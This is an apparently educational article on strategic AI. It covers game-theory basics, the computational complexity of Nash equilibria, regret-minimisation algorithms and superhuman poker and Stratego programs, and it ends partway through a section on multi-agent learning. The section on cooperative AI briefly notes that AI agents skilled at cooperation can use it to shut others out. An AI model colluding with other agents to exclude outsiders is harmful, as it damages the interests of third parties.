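# Strategic AI: how game theory, mechanism design and multi-agent learning apply to agents that reason about one another

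## What is strategic AI, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

Strategic AI is the study of artificial agents whose best action depends on what other agents, human or artificial, will do, when those agents are working out their own best actions in the same way. Examples include a poker program, software that bids in an auction, and a language-model agent (a large language model that can act through tools, memory and messages) that haggles for its owner over a used car. The subject takes most of its theory from game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, and much of its practice from machine learning. The name is informal, and several others are in use.

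### Decisions and games

An agent has a decision problem when its surroundings do not react to it. Choosing whether to carry an umbrella is an example, because carrying one does not affect whether it rains. The problem becomes a game when the result also depends on someone else's choice.

Larson's *Crash Course on Game Theory* uses a restaurant bill to illustrate the difference between a decision problem and a game. Diners who pay for their own meals each have a decision problem, but if they agree beforehand to split the bill evenly, they are playing a game. Suppose four people are eating, and the steak costs $20 more than the pasta but is worth only $12 more to each of them. A diner who pays separately orders pasta. Under the even split, a steak adds just $5 to the diner's own share, so everyone orders it. Each then pays $20 extra for something worth $12 extra, which leaves all four $8 worse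 off than if they had all eaten pasta, even though each made the better choice for themselves.

A game, in the technical sense, is a formal description of such a situation. The players are the agents who choose. An action is something a player can do at a given moment. A strategy is a complete plan that gives an action for every situation in which the player might have to move, including, as Larson stresses, situations that earlier moves have ruled out. When everyone moves once, at the same time, a strategy is just a choice of action. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. Payoffs need not be monetary or selfish, since a player who cares about a friend has payoffs that reflect the friend's welfare. Information is what each player knows when choosing.

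A player's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. The expected payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. Players can be in equilibrium even when all of them would gain by changing together.

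### The prisoner's dilemma

In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each suspect can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

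If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better either way, so Row doesn't need to guess what Column will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The game is symmetric, so Column reasons the same way, and both defect and get 1.

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either gains 2 by switching. If only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches drops from 1 to 0. Randomising does not create another equilibrium, because putting any probability on cooperation, the dominated action, lowers a player's payoff. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1. The restaurant example has the same structure, with ordering steak as defection.

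### The stag hunt

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where a bad outcome is easy to predict, because it has a good outcome that is hard to count on. In Rousseau's story, hunters must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, and one of them sees a hare go by. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) reduces this to two hunters. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

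| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to choose stag, since one who switches alone gets 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose hare, since one who switches alone gets 0 instead of 3. It is not an equilibrium for one to choose stag and the other hare, because the stag hunter would do better by switching to hare.

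These are pure equilibria, in which each hunter settles on one action. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both randomise. Let p be the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p, and hunting hare has a payoff of 3. The two are equal when p = 3/4, so a hunter is then indifferent between the two actions and any mixture of them. If both hunters choose stag with probability 3/4, neither gains by changing alone. On average each gets 3, no more than a hare hunter gets for certain. Both hunt stag only 9 times in 16, and 6 times in 16 one of them hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

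The mixed equilibrium is a fragile prediction of what hunters do, because slightly more confidence in the other hunter makes stag strictly better and slightly less makes hare strictly better. But 3/4 is a useful threshold, since hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do so. Skyrms points out that a cautious hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats the odds as even, will take the hare, because the expected payoff from stag is then 2, against a certain 3. Two hunters can both reason this way without making a mistake and still miss the better outcome.

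So a hunter can know every equilibrium of this game and still not know what to do. Each should do whatever the other will do, and the other is in the same position. Something outside the payoff table, such as a promise or a record of past hunts, has to settle the choice. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection, and two standard criteria disagree here. Payoff dominance favours the stag, because both hunters prefer that equilibrium. Risk dominance favours the hare, because it has the higher expected payoff if the other hunter is equally likely to choose either.

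Hunting stag is riskier when more hunters are needed. Suppose ten hunters must all stay at their posts and, from one hunter's point of view, each of the other nine does so independently with probability q. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if q to the ninth power is at least 3/4, so q must be at least about 97%. With a thousand hunters, q must be at least about 99.97%.

Experience doesn't reliably lead agents to hunt stag either. In the model of cultural evolution that Skyrms considers first, strategies spread when they earn high payoffs, and a population in which nearly everyone hunts hare returns to hunting hare. Even with small random shocks, it spends almost all its time hunting hare. When Skyrms and Robin Pemantle let agents learn whom to hunt with, stag hunters found one another. As long as partnerships adjusted faster than strategies, the remaining agents slowly switched to stag through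 imitation. Skyrms also cites experiments in which people hunt stag despite the risk, so the models that predict hare hunting leave something out.

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. The proof takes less than a page. It considers all the best responses to any given set of strategies, one for each player. If two strategies are both best responses, so is any mixture of them, and a limit of best responses is still a best response. A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that a mapping with these properties has a fixed point, which here means a set of strategies that is a best response to itself. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Nash added that all equilibria give the players the same expected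 payoffs in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not necessarily in other games. In the stag hunt, for example, one pure equilibrium is worth 4 and the other 3.

### Sequence, secrecy and repetition

The tables above assume that both players choose at once. When they move in turn, theorists draw a game tree. Each branching point is a player's turn, each branch is an action, and the payoffs are at the ends. Theorists solve a small tree by working backwards from the ends. In the stag hunt, one hunter might move first, in plain view of the other. If the first goes for the stag, the second gets 4 by joining and 3 by not joining, and so joins. If the first goes for a hare, the second does the same. The first hunter foresees both replies, compares 4 with 3, and hunts stag. Letting one hunter watch the other removes the difficulty. Moving in turn doesn't change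 the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, because the second player defects whatever the first does, and the first, foreseeing that, defects too.

If the first hunter's move is hidden, the second no longer knows which branch they are on, and the tree is equivalent to the original table. A game has imperfect information when a player does not know everything that has happened in it. Poker, with its hidden cards, is the standard case. Private information is valuable in these games, but a player who acts on it risks giving it away. MIT News' *Games people — and machines — play*, a profile of the game theorist Gabriele Farina, gives bluffing as an everyday example of how players protect it.

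Players may also be unsure which game they are in. In Larson's example, two people choose between hockey and soccer. One is known to prefer hockey. The other prefers hockey with probability 2/3 and soccer with probability 1/3, and only that person knows which. Theorists call this a Bayesian game. Strangers often play such games because they seldom know each other's payoffs.

In a repeated game the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before. Take the prisoner's dilemma above and suppose that after each round there is a 60% chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Allow two strategies only: always defect, or "trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects and defecting ever after. Two trigger players earn 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. A constant defector who meets a trigger player earns 5 once and then 1 a round for an expected 1.5 further rounds,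 or 6.5. The full table of expected totals is:

| | Other plays trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **Always defect** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Trigger is now the best response to trigger, and defection is still the best response to defection, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. Skyrms, who performs the same conversion with slightly different payoffs, concludes that repetition changes the problem of cooperation without solving it. Cooperating is now worthwhile, but only for players who trust each other to do it. With these payoffs, the conversion works only if the chance that the game continues is above one half. Below that, defection dominates again. Real repeated games also allow far more than two strategies, and so have far more equilibria.

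A repeated game is the same every round, but in a Markov game, or stochastic game, the players' joint actions change the state of the world, and the next round's payoffs depend on the new state. For example, hunters who kill too many stags this year will find fewer next year. According to Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, Lloyd Shapley introduced the model as an extension of the Markov decision process, which describes a single agent acting in a changing environment. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, developed around the single-agent model. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this model can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Markov games allow for several agents that all adapt.

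### How far the players' interests agree

Games also differ in how closely the players' payoffs move together. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges them along a line. At one end are games of pure common interest, in which whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others'. At the other are games of pure conflict, the most familiar being zero-sum games such as chess. All the games in between are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash.

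The prisoner's dilemma is clearly mixed. Under a strict reading of the definition, the stag hunt is mixed too, even though both hunters rank the same outcome first, because swapping which hunter has the hare and which has nothing helps one and hurts the other. Players whose interests are purely common can still fail. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road get 1 each if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. They want the same thing, but the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one side.

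Two-player zero-sum games are much easier to analyse. Their equilibria are interchangeable, so a player can adopt an equilibrium strategy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has chosen, and that strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. In the stag hunt, a player may get nothing if the two players follow different equilibria. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why AI research concentrated on zero-sum games. They estimated the concentration from citations, using keywords to sort papers by type of game. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The method is crude, and the figures are from 2020, before language-model agents became common.

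Dafoe and colleagues also argue that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two actions each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can usually gain at the expense of the other. They believe pure conflict is also rare in the games people actually play, but they offer no evidence for this beyond the count of possible games, which is weak evidence.

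### What the label covers

No professional body defines "strategic AI", but its uses share the idea of agents that take other agents' reasoning into account. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes strategic behaviour as agents reasoning about the behaviour of other agents. The line between strategic and nonstrategic behaviour is hard to draw. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* observes that researchers have typically just declared particular rules nonstrategic, such as choosing at random or truthfully reporting private information. It proposes a formal test instead.

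*Strategic AI*, a tutorial from the DICE Lab at Royal Holloway, University of London, begins with game theory and multi-agent systems. It then covers a formal language for describing games and software that translates ordinary text into such descriptions, and ends with what agents believe about one another's beliefs. A workshop called "Strategic Engineering" at AAMAS, the main academic conference on autonomous agents, invited researchers to Paphos in May 2026 to help "unlock truly strategic AI". Its examples were buying a car, asking for a homework extension and brainstorming with people one has just met. The organisers were mainly interested in using language models to build formal models of such situations, but the accepted papers ranged more widely and included studies of matching markets, a small version of the party game Mafia, and the collective behaviour of hundreds of language-model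 agents.

Much of the same work goes on under other names. *AI for Mechanism Design and Strategic Decision Making*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, paired the study of strategic choice with mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players bring about a desired outcome. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers groups of language-model agents without relying on the label "strategic AI". In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers, users or society intend, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* calls for incentives that lead "strategic AI agents" to good equilibria.

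Business scholars and defence analysts use "strategic" to describe decisions with large stakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) examines the long-term choices that determine how a firm performs, and whether AI could make them. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) examines whether AI can beat people at forecasting in business. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) contrasts "strategic" with "tactical" and covers how AI may disturb the military balance of power. In strategic AI, by contrast, the word means that one agent's choice depends on another's, even when the stakes are as small as a restaurant bill. The two meanings sometimes overlap. A firm that sets its prices with a rival's reply in mind is playing a game, and so is a state that tries to deter an attack.

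Cooperative AI is largely the part of strategic AI concerned with achieving cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues define it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. A program that only plays two-player poker is strategic but not cooperative, because it gains only what its opponent loses. Dafoe and colleagues also count tools such as machine translation as cooperative AI, though these help people cooperate without needing to reason about anyone. They chose the name because, they argue, labels like "game theory" and "strategic interaction" leave out the social purpose of the work.

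Dafoe and colleagues also separate cooperative AI from alignment. Alignment concerns the "vertical" relation between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Cooperative AI mainly concerns the "horizontal" relation between parties whose preferences all count, and it takes those preferences as given. Two agents can each serve their principals faithfully and still face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma with each other. Skill at cooperating also has dangers, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, because agents can use it to shut others out.

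## How does a machine compute a good strategy when its opponents choose too?

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but a program still has to find one. How hard that is depends mostly on whether the game is zero-sum. Two-player zero-sum games have a fast exact method, as well as learning rules that scale up to poker. For games in general, computer scientists have good reason to think no fast method exists.

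### The minimax theorem

In a penalty kick, the kicker and the goalkeeper each pick a side at the same time. The numbers below are invented probabilities of a goal, which the kicker wants to raise and the keeper wants to lower.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Kick right** | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If the keeper can predict the kick, the kicker does best to shoot right, and scores half the time. If the kicker can predict the dive, the keeper does best to dive left, and concedes 80% of the time. Randomising closes the gap between these two scoring rates. Suppose the kicker shoots left with probability p. The chance of a goal is 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p if the keeper dives left, and 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p if the keeper dives right. The two are equal at p = 3/8, so a kicker who shoots left three times in eight scores 65% of the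 time whatever the keeper does. By a similar calculation, a keeper who dives left half the time concedes 65% of the time whatever the kicker does.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game. This is the minimax theorem, and the shared amount is called the value of the game. A pair of strategies that each guarantee this value is a Nash equilibrium.

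A machine can find the kicker's strategy directly by choosing probabilities L and R and a guaranteed score v, making v as large as possible while keeping 0.4L + 0.8R ≥ v and 0.9L + 0.5R ≥ v. L and R must add up to 1, and neither can be negative. The two inequalities, one for each dive, also cover a keeper who randomises, because the kicker's expected score is then an average of the scores against the two dives and can't be below the lower one. This is a linear program because each expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.

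### Why other games are harder

The method works because whatever is worst for the kicker is best for the keeper. Outside zero-sum games, the strategy with the best guarantee may lead both players to a worse outcome, as hunting hare does in the stag hunt. A program instead has to look for two mixes that are best responses to each other, and since both are unknown, the conditions multiply unknowns together. In a two-player game, the conditions become linear once the set of actions each player uses is fixed, but with 20 actions each, there are about a trillion combinations of sets to try.

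Computer scientists describe the difficulty using a class of problems called PPAD, which is defined by one search problem. In that problem, arrows join a huge set of points into paths, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. There may be 2^n points, too many to list, but a short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist because the path has to stop somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains every search problem that converts efficiently into this one. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if all the others convert efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class.

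Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved this for two-player games in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) and showed that games with more players can be converted into two-player games. The problem isn't classed as NP-complete because that label applies to yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "is there an equilibrium?" is always yes. According to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), it is widely believed that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved this. The survey also notes that, under a standard assumption, the two-player problem stays hard when the payoffs are randomly perturbed, so the difficulty isn't limited to a few specially constructed games.

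### Approximate equilibria and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A program might compute only an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Finding one remains PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink as the game grows. For a fixed ε, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that some approximate equilibrium uses only about (log n)/ε² of each player's n actions, so a program can try every set of that size. The search takes roughly n^(log n) time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The best polynomial-time guarantee, from Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026), is an ε of about 0.3095, which still lets a player gain almost a third of the payoff range by switching.

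Whether a much faster algorithm exists depends on unproved assumptions, and AI systems refuted a well-known one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), in October 2026. Under ETH, 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true, would take time exponential in n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve it in 2^O(n log log n/√log n) time, where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

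Lower bounds that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) are no longer supported. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) gave one such bound, of about n^(log n) time, for finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best available. Similar bounds applied to finding an equilibrium that is best or worst for a given player.

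The main bound, on finding any approximate equilibrium at all, rests on a different assumption. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), Aviad Rubinstein assumed "ETH for PPAD", the hypothesis that the endpoint problem takes roughly 2^n time, where n now measures the length of the program that describes the paths. He concluded that for some fixed ε the n^(log n) search is close to the best possible. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, point out that the new 3-SAT algorithms don't directly contradict this hypothesis. Those algorithms save only logarithmic factors in the exponent, which "roughly 2^n" already allows for. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, extended the result to errors that shrink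 as the game grows. That proof also assumed the PCP for PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI has since proved.

Some of the lost bounds may return in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms whose exponent is the formula's length raised to a power below 1, such as 0.99. They show that many ETH-based bounds then survive with a slight loss. They don't discuss equilibria, but the bound on total payoff appears to qualify, because proofs of this kind turn a formula of size s into a game with about 2^√s actions, and their framework allows conversions of that size. The claimed refutation doesn't make actual games easier to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

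### Regret matching

Linear programming needs the whole payoff table, which is far too large for a game like poker. A program can instead learn by playing. In regret matching, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, a player keeps a running total for each action of what that action would have earned minus what the player actually earned.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player opens with rock and loses to paper. Rock has a regret of 0 because it is the action the player chose. Paper would have drawn, for a regret of 0 − (−1) = 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 1 − (−1) = 2. The player now chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret, so paper has probability 1/3 and scissors 2/3. The table continues the example for two more rounds.

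| Round | Player | Opponent | Total regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Paper | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

In round 3, rock would have lost to paper, so its regret falls by 1. Negative totals count as zero. If no total is positive, the player may choose in any way, but usually picks each move with equal probability.

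The player's overall regret is the largest of these totals, which is how much more the player would have earned by always playing the best single action. Under regret matching, overall regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so the regret per round goes to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the expected regret per round is at most about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds.

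In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose Row and Column each end with a regret of at most ε per round, and Row earned an average of u per round, so Column earned −u. Row's low regret means that no single row would have earned more than u + ε against Column's average mix. Column's low regret means that no single column would have held Row below u − ε against Row's average mix. So when both play their average mixes, Row gets between u − ε and u + ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. The argument applies only to the averages. The strategies in individual rounds can keep cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who drifts towards paper pushes the other towards scissors.

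The proof depends on Column's payoff being the negative of Row's. In other games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carry on as before. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go they crash and get −3 each. If they take turns, each averages 1/2. Against a driver who goes half the time, always going would average −1 and always waiting would earn 0, so neither driver has any regret. But if each driver independently went half the time, they would crash one time in four and average −1/2, and either would be better off always waiting. The drivers' average strategies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, because they leave out the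 coordination that prevented crashes.

A correlated equilibrium must meet a stricter condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player learns which action the draw has assigned to them and must still have no reason to do something else. A traffic light at the junction meets this condition, since a driver who sees red expects the other to go. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players reach the set of correlated equilibria if they track a separate regret for each swap of one action for another. Linear programming can find either kind of equilibrium when the payoff table is small enough to write out. No such simple learning rule is likely to find Nash equilibria quickly in every game, because it would give a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem.

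### From tables to game trees

A poker strategy is a plan for every hand and every sequence of bets. Thirty binary decisions already allow about a billion plans, so keeping a regret for each plan is impractical. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta solved this problem in 2007 with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a separate regret matcher at each information set. An information set is a group of positions that the player can't tell apart, such as all the deals consistent with the player's own cards and the bets so far.

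Harold Kuhn's three-card poker shows one step of the calculation. Each player puts in one chip, gets one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and can then bet one more chip. Suppose a player with the queen faces a bet. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. At this point in training, the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack half the time. Since the two cards are equally likely, a bet from the king has weight 1/2 and a bet from the jack 1/4. Calling is worth 1/2 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1/2, and folding is worth 3/4 × (−1) = −3/4. A player who now calls half the time gets −5/8, so the regret for calling rises by 1/8 and the regret for folding falls by 1/8. The player will call more often, which makes bluffing less profitable. If the opponent comes to bluff a third of the time, calling and folding are both worth −2/3, and neither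 regret changes.

The weights cover chance and the opponent's choices but leave out the player's own. Each weight is therefore counterfactual, measuring how often a point in the game would arise if the player were trying to reach it. If the weights included the player's own choices, a player who had stopped entering some part of the game would learn nothing more about it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets. If the matcher at each information set drives its average regret toward zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The work per pass grows with the number of positions instead of the number of plans.

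### Poker: Libratus and Pluribus

In 2015 a group in Alberta used a variant of CFR to solve two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes almost exactly. When players can choose their bet sizes, the game has around 10^161 decision points, so programs first solve a simplified version that groups similar hands and bets, then search for a better strategy during play.

Search is straightforward in chess, where a program can look ahead from the current position and ignore how it got there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain that this doesn't work when information is hidden, because the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. A big bluff works only if the player would make the same bet with a strong hand. Poker programs therefore compute the remaining play for every hand the players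 might hold. In the safe version of this search, the new strategy must not leave the opponent better off with any hand than the original strategy did.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, combined a CFR plan with this kind of search. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, winning an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Their next program, Pluribus, played six-player hold'em. In 2019 it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Its basic plan cost about $150 to compute. The convergence proof doesn't apply to six-player games, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well is its record in these matches.

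### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when that piece fights. Hold'em has 1,326 possible private hands, whereas Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, so a program can't work through them all as the poker programs do.

DeepMind's DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used no search. It learned through self-play, meaning games against itself, with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy. The penalty prevents the cycling that otherwise occurs in self-play. Each time learning settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference and the process repeated. DeepNash won nearly all its games against earlier Stratego programs, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in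 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among players on the Gravon website. Sokota and colleagues counter that most strong players had left Gravon by then. They also note that DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, where most of the top players who faced it beat it. They built the rival program, so they have an interest in the comparison. DeepMind told them that DeepNash's code no longer runs, so the two programs can't play each other.

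Ataraxos, built by a team that includes Gabriele Farina's group at MIT, also learns by self-play from nothing but the rules. Its main innovation is to tie the size of each learning step to the strength of a pull towards random play. Both are large early in training, so the program improves quickly without cycling between strategies. Both then shrink together, which lets it settle on a sharper strategy without becoming predictable too soon. Separate networks learn to arrange the pieces and to move them.

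Ataraxos also searches, by a route that avoids listing every arrangement:

1. A "belief" network, which trained on self-play games where the true answers were available, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program draws many sample boards from these guesses.
2. For each candidate move, it plays forward from the sample boards, up to 40 moves deep, and averages the move network's estimates of who is winning.
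3. It treats the averages as one more batch of training data, makes a single learning step for the current decision only, and picks its move at random from the improved probabilities.

In the team's tests, search raised the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty that keeps the searched strategy close to the trained one, search lowered the rating to 1,733.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom a veteran of the tournament calls the best player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. This makes the score more convincing than that of a short match, but it doesn't show how close the strategy is to equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a game this large. At the 2025 world championship, attendees won 2 of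 40 games against Ataraxos. Training cost less than $8,000 by the team's estimate (MIT News reports under $10,000), compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

It isn't clear how much of this machinery other games need. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play a fast war game with hidden information, using ordinary self-play and a reward only for winning. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They deployed a version that used a running average of the network's parameters because it consistently played better than the latest version. The regret proof is about averaging strategies rather than parameters, so it doesn't explain why this helped.

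### Where the guarantees stop

Adding a third player removes the guarantees even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who makes no choices and loses whatever the other two win in total. A stag hunt with such a bystander is zero-sum, but the hunters find it just as hard to coordinate on an equilibrium. Approximation guarantees also weaken as players are added. With k players, a standard fast algorithm ensures only that nobody can gain more than 1 − 1/k of the payoff range, or 90% of it with ten players, by changing strategy alone. Better algorithms exist, but Deng and colleagues note that their guarantees also weaken towards 100% as the number of players grows. They proved that, if ETH for PPAD holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed error below 100% for every number of players.

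In mixed-motive games, players can have low regret and still do badly. Suppose two regret matchers both cooperate in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and get 3 each. Defecting would have earned 5, so each assigns defection a regret of 2 and cooperation a regret of 0. Both defect from then on and get 1 a round. The regret calculation treats the other player's moves as fixed, so it ignores how defecting changes what that player does next.

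Low regret also doesn't help players choose among equilibria. In the stag hunt, two players who always hunt hare have no regret, and neither do two who always hunt stag. A version of this problem arose for Ataraxos in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from the others. Its two-player version averaged a record 24.65 points out of 25, but its partner came from the same training run and shared its conventions. A partner with different conventions could read the same hint differently, and the two would then lose points even though each was playing its part of a good equilibrium.

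## What happens when all the agents are learning at once?

Regret matching treats the other player's moves as fixed, and so does most reinforcement learning. The usual convergence proofs assume that a given action in a given state always leads to the same probabilities of rewards and next states, so an agent's estimates settle as it gathers experience. A second learner breaks this assumption. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is worth 4p if the other hunter hunts stag with probability p. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the first hunter is still learning, the value of hunting stag falls from 3.6 to 2, and the first hunter's earlier experience is out of date. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms lose their convergence guarantees as a result.

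### Two learners who never settle

A small game shows how this goes wrong. One player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be large. The other chooses y and wants it to be small. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each player repeatedly takes a small step of size η in the direction that improves their own result. The slope of xy is y for the first player and x for the second, so if they move at the same time:

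x becomes x + ηy, and y becomes y − ηx.

Before a step, the squared distance from equilibrium is x² + y². After it, the squared distance is (x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)², which equals (1 + η²)(x² + y²) because the cross terms cancel. The distance therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, even though each player's move would have been an improvement if the other player had stood still. With η = 0.1, players who start at (1, 0) move to (1, −0.1), then to (0.99, −0.2), and spiral outwards. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from equilibrium. If η is 0.01 and they take 10,000 steps, the distance grows by only 65%, but no step size makes it shrink.

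*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found a similar failure in repeated matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. In 50 training runs, ordinary gradient learners never reached the equilibrium of playing heads half the time. *NExT-Game* (2026), an ICML workshop on learning in games, used the phrase "dynamically irrelevant" for equilibria that may be of little use for predicting what learning agents do.

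### Self-play, populations and central critics

In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself that changes whenever it does. Training can therefore cycle, with the agent beating its latest version but losing to older ones. A common remedy is to save earlier versions and draw some opponents from them.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, take this further. Each player has a growing pool of strategies, starting with random play, and training repeats four steps:

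1. Play the strategies in the pools against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and compute a mixture of strategies for each player, for example an equilibrium.
3. Train a new strategy for each player against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures.
4. Add the new strategies to the pools.

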